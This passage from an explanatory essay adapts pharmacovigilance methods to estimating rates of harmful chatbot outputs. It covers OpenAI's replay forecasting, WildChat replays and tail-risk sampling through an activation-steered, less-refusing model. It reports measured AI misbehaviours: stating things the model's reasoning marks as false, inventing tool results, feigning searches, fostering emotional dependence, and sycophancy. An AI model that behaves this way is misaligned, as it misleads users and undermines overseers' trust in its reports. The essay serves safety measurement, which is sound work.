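A's weighted rate is 550 in 2 million, or 27.5 per 100,000, and B's is 33 per 100,000. These match the standardised rates because the two models' combined traffic happens to be an even mix. The score adds nothing to standardisation when there is only one characteristic. It becomes useful with twenty, because a regression can still estimate it when most cells in a table would be empty.

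*Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Shi and Luo, 2021) sets out what this method assumes. Every kind of user must have some chance of using either model. If only one in 500 responses of some kind came from A, each of those would count 500 times, and a single grading mistake could distort the result. Analysts must also have measured everything that affects both the choice of model and the harm. This is hard to do with chat logs, which seldom record a user's mental health or intentions.

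Shi and Luo propose a way to update the estimate using each new batch of data and a stored summary of the earlier ones. This would suit companies that delete conversations after a month. The propensity score may need refitting because the users who choose a model change over time. *Sequential Cohort Design Applying Propensity Score Matching to Analyze the Comparative Effectiveness* describes fitting separate scores in successive periods when a new drug competes with an older one. The people who try a new AI model in its first week probably also differ from those who arrive three months later.

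A Sentinel data partner such as an insurer usually covers patients on both drugs, so it can compare them within its own records. An AI developer's logs normally contain only its own models, so the effects of any peculiarity in its records, such as an age check that misses many teenagers, can't be separated from the effects of the model. Cloud hosts and services like OpenRouter handle models from several developers, so they may be the best places to compare rival models, at least for the traffic they carry.

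### Compare users with themselves or with the past

Self-controlled designs compare each person with themselves at different times, rather than with other people. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether the antibiotic clarithromycin triggers heart attacks. Researchers checked whether people in Hong Kong who had had a heart attack were more likely to be taking the drug in the 14 days before it than in 100 other 14-day periods. Anything that stays the same about a person, such as their genes, can't bias this comparison, even if nobody has measured it.

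A related design, the self-controlled case series, starts from the exposure instead and compares how often the event occurs in the period afterwards and at other times. An AI company could use it when it moves users to a new version. Suppose these users received 60 harmful responses in the four weeks before the move and 45 in the two weeks after it. The weekly rate rose from 15 to 22.5, a ratio of 1.5. If they used the chatbot more after the move, the company would have to compare rates per response.

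The design works best for a brief exposure and a sudden event with a known date. It therefore suits a harmful response, which has an exact time, better than a slow slide into dependence. Old responses can also affect new ones. If the old version has spent 40 messages agreeing with someone's delusion, the new version starts with those messages in its context. Analysts could leave out conversations that began before the move to the new version. Because the design includes only people who had the event, it gives a ratio rather than a rate.

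It can also go wrong when the event affects the later exposure. *Delayed Exposures and Pre-Exposure Periods in Self-Controlled Case Series Studies* gives the example of a child who has a convulsion shortly before a measles vaccination is due. The parents or doctor may postpone the vaccination, so the weeks just before vaccination contain unusually few convulsions, which makes the vaccine look more dangerous than it is. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* reports a similar drop in events in the 28 days before vaccination, and the researchers treated those days as a separate period. AI users who can choose their version might also switch after a bad response. If the company switches everyone on a fixed date, users' experiences can't affect when they switch.

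But then any other change on that date looks like an effect of the new version. One remedy is to add an active comparator to the design, as *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* recommends. If users who stayed on the old version had a ratio of 1.2 over the same weeks, dividing 1.5 by 1.2 leaves 1.25 for the new version.

Historical comparison is the simplest design and probably the one that companies will use most. It compares the number of events after a change with the number expected from an earlier period. It is quick, and a long history makes the expected number fairly precise. However, *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways the past can differ from the present, including the season, the people and how doctors detect and code illness. The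 paper also found that the method raises many false alarms.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network, nearly made this kind of mistake. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls testing its weekly monitoring on old data about two whooping cough vaccines. Earlier trials had led the team to expect fewer seizures with the newer vaccine, but the data showed more. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years. Once the team adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine showed the lower risk. An AI company could make the same mistake if it releases a new model while its grader is improving.

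Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they sampled over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Conversations on the riskiest subjects also became more common, but the rates rose within those subjects too, so the mix of subjects can't fully explain the rise. Users also showed more signs of vulnerability over the period, perhaps because they had become more comfortable confiding in Claude. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from the model.

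### Assign users to versions at random

Within one company, randomly assigning each user to one of two versions solves most of these problems. The two groups will be alike on average in age, mood, intentions and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. They also live through the same news and school holidays.

Comparing rates of rare harms still requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 harmful outputs per 100,000, at the usual 5% significance level, a company would have to grade about 860,000 responses from each version. To detect a difference between 5 and 6 per 100,000, it would have to grade about 8.6 million from each.

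Companies already run such experiments, known as A/B tests, but they don't always measure harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the test that preceded the flattering GPT-4o update. A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The test didn't measure flattery in enough detail, and even with perfect random assignment, a test can compare versions only on the outcomes it measures.

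It seems best to assign users, rather than single responses, to model versions, because a chatbot may remember earlier conversations and carry the effect of one version into the next. The company should also count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they leave. If a stricter version drives away people with dangerous requests, its remaining traffic will look safer per response. Measuring affected users as a share of everyone assigned avoids this distortion, but the company still can't see whether the people who left got what they wanted from a rival. Each version also needs its own correction for grader errors.

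Even if OpenAI and Anthropic each ran a perfect experiment, they would learn only how their own versions compared among their own users, not which company's model is safer. A service that offers both companies' models could in principle randomly assign consenting customers to one or the other, but the result would apply only to that service's customers, who may be mostly programmers. Replaying the same conversations through both models would hold the prompts fixed, but Williams and colleagues found that differences between the replay and the real product caused more error than changes in the mix of conversations.

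### Check every week without extra false alarms

A network would want to check for problems every week, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. If it tests each week's new data separately at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data collected so far each week lowers that chance, because each test reuses earlier data, but it is still roughly 32% after 50 tests.

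The Vaccine Safety Datalink had to solve this problem when it began weekly monitoring. It first used a sequential test that required the team to choose in advance how large an increase to look for, and that choice could determine the result. Suppose there are 120 events when 100 were expected. The test will favour an increase if "no increase" is compared with a 20% increase, but will favour no increase if the comparison is with a doubling, because 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200. Davis describes the team's discomfort at getting opposite answers about the same vaccine.

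Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, developed a test that uses whatever increase fits the data best. It is called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the version for counts of rare events, which uses the Poisson distribution:

$$\text{LLR} = (\mu - c) + c\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{\mu}\right)$$

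Here $c$ is the number of events so far, and $\mu$ is the number expected if nothing has changed. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the best-fitting increase explains the data than no increase does. It is set to zero when $c$ is no greater than $\mu$. The network raises an alarm as soon as the LLR reaches a critical value, which it looks up before monitoring starts.

Suppose a model's established rate is 5 harmful outputs per 100,000, and graders read 40,000 responses a week, so they should find two harmful ones a week. After five weeks they expect 10 but have found 20:

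$$\text{LLR} = (10 - 20) + 20\,\ln 2 = -10 + 13.86 = 3.86$$

Whether this is enough for an alarm depends on how long the network planned to monitor, because a longer plan allows more chances for a false alarm. Kulldorff and Silva measure that length by the number of events expected by the end of monitoring. These are their critical values for a 5% chance of any false alarm over the whole period.

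| Plan ends at | Length in this example | Critical value | Critical value if an alarm needs at least 3 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 expected events | 10 weeks | 3.63 | 3.29 |
| 60 expected events | 30 weeks | 3.86 | 3.59 |
| 80 expected events | 40 weeks | 3.91 | 3.66 |

A value of 3.86 clearly raises an alarm under a ten-week plan, barely does so under a 30-week plan (3.863 against a threshold of 3.856), and falls short under a 40-week plan. If the network had decided beforehand to ignore any alarm based on fewer than three events, 3.86 would be enough under all three plans. The network must fix the plan in advance, since a company could otherwise extend it after seeing an unfavorable result. These thresholds allow for a check after every event, so they are slightly stricter than weekly checks need.

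A short plan often misses smaller increases. If the true rate doubles, the ten-week plan has a 92% chance of raising an alarm, and when it does, the alarm comes after about three and a half weeks on average. If the rate rises by half, the chance of an alarm is only 45%. Extending the plan to 100 expected events, or 50 weeks here, raises that chance to 98%. Kulldorff and Silva argue that in safety monitoring it is usually inexpensive to continue for a few more months, while every week of delay exposes more people to the product.

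*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that the test also treats the expected number as exactly known. If the true expected number in the example was 12 and not 10, the LLR would be 2.2, far below any of the critical values. An old rate based on 25 harmful outputs could easily be wrong by that much. Counting events that reviewers later reject causes a similar problem. If a second panel decided that 3 of the 20 outputs were harmless, the LLR would fall to 2.0. It would be better to wait for the panel before counting an event, since adding a missed event late does not increase false alarms. The Poisson formula also assumes independent events, so here too it is safer to count affected users.

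MaxSPRT doesn't correct for confounding. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) found that historical comparisons using MaxSPRT still raised too many false alarms until the researchers also calibrated the results. An alarm should therefore start an investigation. In the Datalink's best-known success, weekly monitoring suggested that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused more seizures than giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Further analyses confirmed about twice the risk, and US health authorities changed their advice for young children.

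### Changes that look like a change in the model

Before blaming the model for an alarm, investigators should check what else changed that week.

| What changed | Why the rate might move | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | It flags different responses | Grade the same responses with the old and new graders |
| The system prompt | The product behaves differently although the model's weights are the same | Record each prompt as a new version |
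| School terms | Homework questions disappear in the holidays, so other uses make up more of the traffic | Standardise by use and age group, or compare with the same weeks last year |
| News events | People test the chatbot with prompts like those in the story, or confide in it more | Compare the number of risky prompts as well as the responses |
| Prices and promotions | A different kind of user arrives | Separate new users from existing ones |
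| Data coverage | A partner adds or loses a type of traffic | Check the coverage table |

OpenAI changed GPT-4o three times in less than a week in April 2025, so a weekly rate for "GPT-4o" would have averaged three different versions of the product. By OpenAI's account, it started rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the old model, which took about a day.

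Promotions can also have a large effect on how people use a model. Programming often made up over 80% of the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter until late November 2025, when role-play, academic and technology uses grew noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues link the change to free access through consumer apps. Any rise in harmful outputs that month could have come entirely from the new users.

A developer's best check may be to keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version. A news story, a holiday or a new grader should affect both groups. If the rate rises from 5 to 8 per 100,000 on the new version and from 5 to 7 on the old one, most of the rise has a cause other than the new version. The old group needs enough graded responses for a reliable rate, and the developer has to pay to keep the old version running. It also shouldn't keep anyone on a version with a dangerous fault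 that the new one fixes.

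## Estimate rates from outside by replaying conversations

Every method so far requires AI companies to run queries on their own logs, and they may refuse. The main alternative is to replay old conversations. Researchers take a conversation up to one of the user's messages, have the model they want to study write the next response, and grade it. Anyone with a public set of conversations can do this, although most of the evidence that it works comes from OpenAI's private ones.

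OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's current methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### How OpenAI's replay works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from the current model's recent traffic. Choose one of the user's messages in each and delete everything after it. (What remains is called the prompt below.)
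2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each known kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

The prompts come from ordinary use, so the result is a rate per response in that use. The model is unlikely to recognise the replay as a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

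A replay covers only one response, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model over the next 20 messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The team tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

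When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%). OpenAI's tests built from earlier models' failures got 7 of the same 13 right (54%). Only four of the 13 comparisons come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, though the replay got all four right. Three of the older tests' six misses were for extremism, where every model had passed every test, so the tests predicted no change. For smaller changes the replay had no advantage, getting 8 of 14 comparisons right while the older tests got 9.

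Forecasting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger than that. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true something that its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
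| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The calculator forecast was 21 times too low. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been about three times too low.

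That assumption of no change turned out to be hard to beat. The team had registered a score for comparing the two, the average over all 20 categories of

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the forecast rate, $N$ is the number of real responses graded, and $K$ is the number that showed the misbehaviour. A lower score is better. The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test did not support the claim that it beats assuming no change (p-value = 0.66).

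The score gives most weight to common misbehaviours, so two categories largely decided the result. The replay would have had the better average without fabricated facts (the top row of the table), but would have been much further behind without invented tool results. The registered analysis had mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000, and correcting it to 267.7 made the no-change forecast look better.

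Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favors a forecast of no change. But the replay was closer to the real rate than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer mostly needs warning of large changes, so the replay is probably more useful than the overall score suggests.

### Separate a bad replica from a change in the prompts

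A forecast can fail because people send the new model different prompts, or because the replay environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running a further replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own traffic instead of GPT-5.2's. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r_{\text{old prompts}}}{r_{\text{real}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old prompts}}}{r_{\text{new prompts}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new prompts}}}{r_{\text{real}}}$$

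Here $r_{\text{old prompts}}$ is GPT-5.4's rate when replayed on GPT-5.2's prompts, $r_{\text{new prompts}}$ is its rate when replayed on its own prompts, and $r_{\text{real}}$ is its rate in production. The middle ratio shows the effect of the change in prompts. The last ratio shows the effect of the environment, because both of its rates come from the same model and the same source of prompts.

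Suppose the three rates are 15, 10 and 20 per 100,000. The change in prompts multiplies the forecast by 1.5, and the environment multiplies it by 0.5. Together they multiply it by 0.75, so the forecast looks fairly good only because the two errors partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator use. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating responses with different software from the real product's, and has since fixed this. Taking prompts from the most recent weeks might reduce the rest.

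The environment may also explain why the replay predicted the direction of a change better than the rate itself. The team predicted the direction by comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so any fault that affected both equally cancelled out.

Agents are harder to replay because they change files and accounts as they work. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team instead had another model simulate what each tool would have returned in a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

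As a test of realism, GPT-5.4 judged which ending in each pair was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%. But GPT-5.4 was also the simulator, and a different judge might detect differences that it misses.

### Replay public conversations instead

The public WildChat collection contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymised transcripts. An outside group can replay these conversations through any model it can use.

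Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. They also used the estimates to predict which of two models would misbehave less and were right 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance.

Outsiders usually can't show the grader a model's private reasoning. The team measured how much this reduces accuracy, as did Sheahan and Carroll. The two averages differ because they cover different models. Both rows below cover the misalignment categories (such as lying about tools) and exclude disallowed content.

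| Source | Models | Average error with reasoning | Average error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 | 3.6 times | 4.0 times |

The loss is modest on average, and in the three-model comparison it could be due to chance. But the error roughly tripled in one category, presenting uncertain information as certain.

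Replaying old conversations can reveal faults in newer models. GPT-5.1 misused its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat as in real use, although the conversations were well over a year older than the model. But WildChat is poor at predicting how agents behave. Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories that seemed most connected to agentic work, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. The prediction errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that figure, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11.

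WildChat is also an unusual sample. About two-thirds of the replayed conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. People who knew that researchers would publish their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, so using WildChat to estimate rates of harm to users in crisis would be risky.

### Only OpenAI's records have checked the method

All of these error figures come from comparing replays with OpenAI's production traffic. Anyone can replay WildChat through Claude or Gemini, but only Anthropic or Google could check the resulting rate against the real one. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI models, so the dataset may represent ChatGPT's users better than other companies' users.

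OpenAI's own test also ran WildChat through the same safety systems as its real product, an advantage an outside auditor would lack. Outsiders would normally use the API, which may have a different system prompt and different filters. The environment caused the largest errors even for OpenAI, so an outsider's errors could be considerably worse than the published ones.

The same GPT-5 grader labelled both the replayed and the real responses. If it wrongly flagged harmless responses equally often in both sets, the two rates would agree even though both were too high. The comparison therefore shows how well a replay reproduces OpenAI's measurements, not whether those measurements are accurate.

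Sheahan and Carroll produced the ranking mentioned earlier by replaying 10,000 WildChat conversations with each of 15 models. For the 11 models also scored by Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. This agreement is encouraging, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may largely measure ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

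Outsiders may soon see more of OpenAI's evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week arrangement in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine its internal alignment evaluations. If several companies gave similar access and extended it to production rates, outsiders could check whether replays work for models other than OpenAI's.

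A network could also help without collecting each harm rate. In this proposed scheme, every company would replay the same public conversations through its full product, compare the results with its own traffic, and report only the average error across all categories. If a company reported the error for each category, outsiders could combine it with their own replay to work out the private rate.

### Extrapolate from the riskiest prompts

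Replays have the same problem with rare events as real records. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

But researchers can run the same prompt many times, which they can't do with real traffic. This lets them estimate $p(x)$, the probability that the model responds harmfully to prompt $x$, even when a single response would almost certainly be harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led study, used these probabilities to predict what would happen with far more prompts than it had tested.

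They start with a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts and take the ten with the highest $p(x)$. For each one they calculate a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that among the riskiest prompts the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fit the line and extend it. In terms of the probabilities, this means

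$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the level of risk that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and the constants $C$ and $k$ come from the fitted line.

In this invented example, the top two rows come from testing and the others are forecasts.

| Number of prompts, $n$ | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Risk that one prompt in $n$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
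| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the middle column by two-thirds. Even if none of the 1,000 test prompts produced a harmful response in an ordinary test, we should expect one prompt among 100,000 similar ones to produce one about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, including some with as few as 100 test prompts, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

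Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, whereas a popular chatbot answers billions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements near the surface. Either prediction fails if the pattern changes beyond the measured range, and ten prompts are not much evidence that it won't.

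The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source. Here another model wrote both sets, all as attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, so the forecasts describe the worst of many such attempts, or the chance that at least one succeeds. They don't estimate the share of a chatbot's ordinary responses that are harmful.

### Sample a less safe version and reweight

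Running a prompt many times becomes expensive when $p(x)$ is tiny. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make a less safe version of the model, collect responses from that, and give each response a weight that corrects for the switch:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{target}}(y_i \mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

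Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the responses from the less safe version, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The fraction compares how likely each version is to write $y_i$. Researchers can calculate it because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 times, and the less safe version does so 20% of the time. Among 500 responses from the less safe version, about 100 will be harmful. If each is 2,000 times less likely from the original model, its weight is 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's actual rate. If the 500 responses came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

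The team makes the less safe version by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity as it writes, which makes it less likely to refuse. They also blend the two versions or switch back to the original after the opening words, because the estimate's weights become erratic if the versions differ too much. The estimate will usually miss any kind of harmful output that the original model can produce but the altered one almost never does.

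Grader errors can greatly distort the estimate because harmless responses have much larger weights than harmful ones, about 1.25 on average in this example. Wrongly flagging one harmless response would add 0.0025 to the estimate, 25 times the true probability.

Angell and colleagues tried the method on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open-weight models. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also showed that trying each request only once is misleading. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

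The risk depended heavily on wording. One question about spreading xenophobia had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful response from Llama, while the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases had a 28% chance. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next person asks the same thing in different words.

The team then used some of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so both groups must have included paraphrases of nearly every request. Predicting the risk of new requests would be a harder test.

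The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can apply it to open-weight models but not to ChatGPT or Claude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement with RareTrap, which needs only the model's responses. RareTrap generates artificial prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth three times, and 30% of the responses in the final group pass the threshold, the probability of a response passing it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

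So far they have used it to study extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power, not harm to users. Its prompts are also strings of tokens that a formula selects, unlike anything most people would type. Eshra and colleagues say the results should not be read "as estimates of deployment prevalence".

### Turn the risk on a prompt into a rate

The rate in deployment is the average of $p(x)$ over the prompts that people really send:

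$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)$$

If 1 prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a certain crime, and the model helps 1% of the time, those prompts add 1 in a million to the rate. Without representative prompts, even a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ can't give the rate.

| Method | What it estimates | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying recent private conversations | The rate in deployment, for fairly common harms | The company's conversations and the model |
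| Replaying WildChat | A rough rate in ordinary chat | Access to the model |
| Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts | The worst risk in a larger set of similar prompts, or the chance of at least one harmful response | Many responses, or the probabilities of particular ones |
| Reweighted sampling | The risk on a given prompt | The model's weights |
| RareTrap | A probability for artificial prompts | Access to the model |

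A developer has both the model's weights and representative prompts, so it could replay conversations while sampling risky ones more heavily and correcting for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling, and Angell and colleagues leave estimates for realistic prompts to future work, but neither group has tried combining the sampling with replays.

For example, a filter might mark 10,000 of 10 million real prompts as risky. The developer then picks 1,000 of these at random, generates 500 reweighted responses to each, and finds an average risk of 1 in 10,000. The risky prompts would therefore produce about one harmful response in total, a rate of 1 in 10 million across all prompts. This takes 500,000 responses, whereas counting 100 such events directly would take about a billion.

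Leaving out the unmarked prompts could make the estimate too low. If their average risk is also 1 in 10 million, they double the rate, and the developer would have to sample them as well to find out. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once the new model offers a new ability, such as controlling a bank account. For those, the developer has to invent prompts before release and count real outputs afterwards.

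## Test whether the network gives right answers

Analysts who combine summaries from many sites want the answer that the pooled records would give, and they want it to be true. Drug-safety researchers have largely solved the problem of matching the pooled analysis. Sentinel's distributed regression, for example, agreed with it to about 12 decimal places. But pooled records contain the same confounding, wrong diagnosis codes and missing patients as the separate ones. If those errors make a harmless drug look dangerous, a network that reproduces the pooled analysis exactly will give the same wrong answer.

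Researchers test their methods on questions whose answers they already know. A positive control is a comparison with a known effect, such as a drug and a side effect it causes. A negative control is a comparison with no real effect, such as antidepressants and ingrown nails. A good method finds an effect in the positive controls and none in the negative ones.

### Sentinel's tests on known side effects

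According to the Sentinel Initiative, four of its workgroups tested the network's standard programs on side effects doctors already knew about. One group compared the risk of severe low blood sugar between two diabetes drugs, glyburide and glipizide.

Carnahan, Gagne and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the US Food and Drug Administration Sentinel Analysis Tools*, tested whether Sentinel could detect that warfarin, which prevents blood clots, causes bleeding in the stomach and gut. They compared 141,398 people who had just started warfarin with people who had just started statins, which shouldn't affect bleeding. They used records from 14 data partners and matched similar patients using propensity scores.

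| How they compared the patients | Hazard ratio for bleeding | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One statin user for each warfarin user, compared within pairs | 2.78 | 2.36 to 3.28 |
| A varying number of statin users for each warfarin user, compared within matched sets | 3.10 | 2.76 to 3.49 |
| One statin user for each warfarin user, ignoring the pairs | 2.22 | 1.97 to 2.49 |

All three analyses found the excess risk of bleeding, but the ranges in the last two rows don't overlap. The excess risk was highest early in treatment, and the warfarin users tended to drop out of the data sooner. Comparing within pairs is probably fairer because it uses only the time when both patients were still under observation.

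Sentinel also found the known link between the antibiotic clindamycin and *C. difficile*, a gut infection. Among 807,769 matched pairs of patients, 840 people on clindamycin developed the infection, compared with 290 on penicillin, for a hazard ratio of 2.90. The investigators had to leave out three of the 13 data partners because their propensity models didn't fit properly.

These results are encouraging, but both effects were nearly threefold and the investigators knew what they were looking for. The tests don't show whether Sentinel could detect a 20% increase, or how often it would raise a false alarm.

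Sentinel's pilot, Mini-Sentinel, got one well-known comparison badly wrong. It found a gut bleeding rate of 1.6 with the newer drug dabigatran and 3.5 with warfarin, so dabigatran looked more than twice as safe. But an NHS summary of a later study reports that in randomised trials, gut bleeding was 41% more common with dabigatran. The Mini-Sentinel rates weren't adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients, which may explain much of the contradiction.

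### Hundreds of known answers

A few successes could be luck, so the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), the project behind the data model of that name, ran a much larger test. Madigan and colleagues describe the test, which used 399 pairs of a drug and one of four health problems: heart attack, acute kidney injury, acute liver injury or bleeding in the upper gut. The drug's label warned of the problem in 165 pairs, the positive controls, while the other 234 were negative controls, where neither the label nor the literature gave any reason to suspect the drug. The team ran about 1,300 versions of seven study designs on five American databases.

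They measured how often each version gave a higher estimate for a randomly chosen positive control than for a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 50%. The best version for each database and health problem scored between 76% and 100%, and always compared patients with themselves. Many other versions scored close to 50%. The top scores are probably a little too high, because the team picked the best of 1,300 versions using their scores on these same controls.

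The confidence intervals did much worse. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. On the negative controls, where the true ratio is 1, intervals from the self-controlled case series contained it 76% of the time on average. Intervals from case-control studies, which compare the past drug use of people with and without the health problem, contained it 63% of the time. The other five designs averaged less than 50%. These figures come from each design's best-scoring versions.

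The intervals fail because they reflect only random error. Random error shrinks as the number of records grows, but systematic error, such as confounding, stays the same. A very large database can therefore produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Estimates from AI companies, which have billions of responses, would be especially prone to this.

*Replication of the OMOP experiment in Europe* (2013) repeated the test with the same 165 positive and 234 negative controls in six databases from Denmark, Italy and the Netherlands. Some versions again scored above 80%, and the self-controlled designs again did best, so the pattern isn't limited to American records.

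OMOP couldn't check the intervals on its positive controls because nobody knew the exact size of those effects. A later benchmark added simulated cases to negative controls to create effects of known size, then tested five common designs on four large databases. In most contexts, only half of the 95% intervals contained the true value (Schuemie, Cepeda and colleagues, 2020, *Supplementary data for 'How Confident Are We About Observational Findings in Healthcare'*). The team later fixed a programming error in one analysis, which improved the results somewhat but didn't change the conclusions.

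### A bruised toe and 1.38 million estimates

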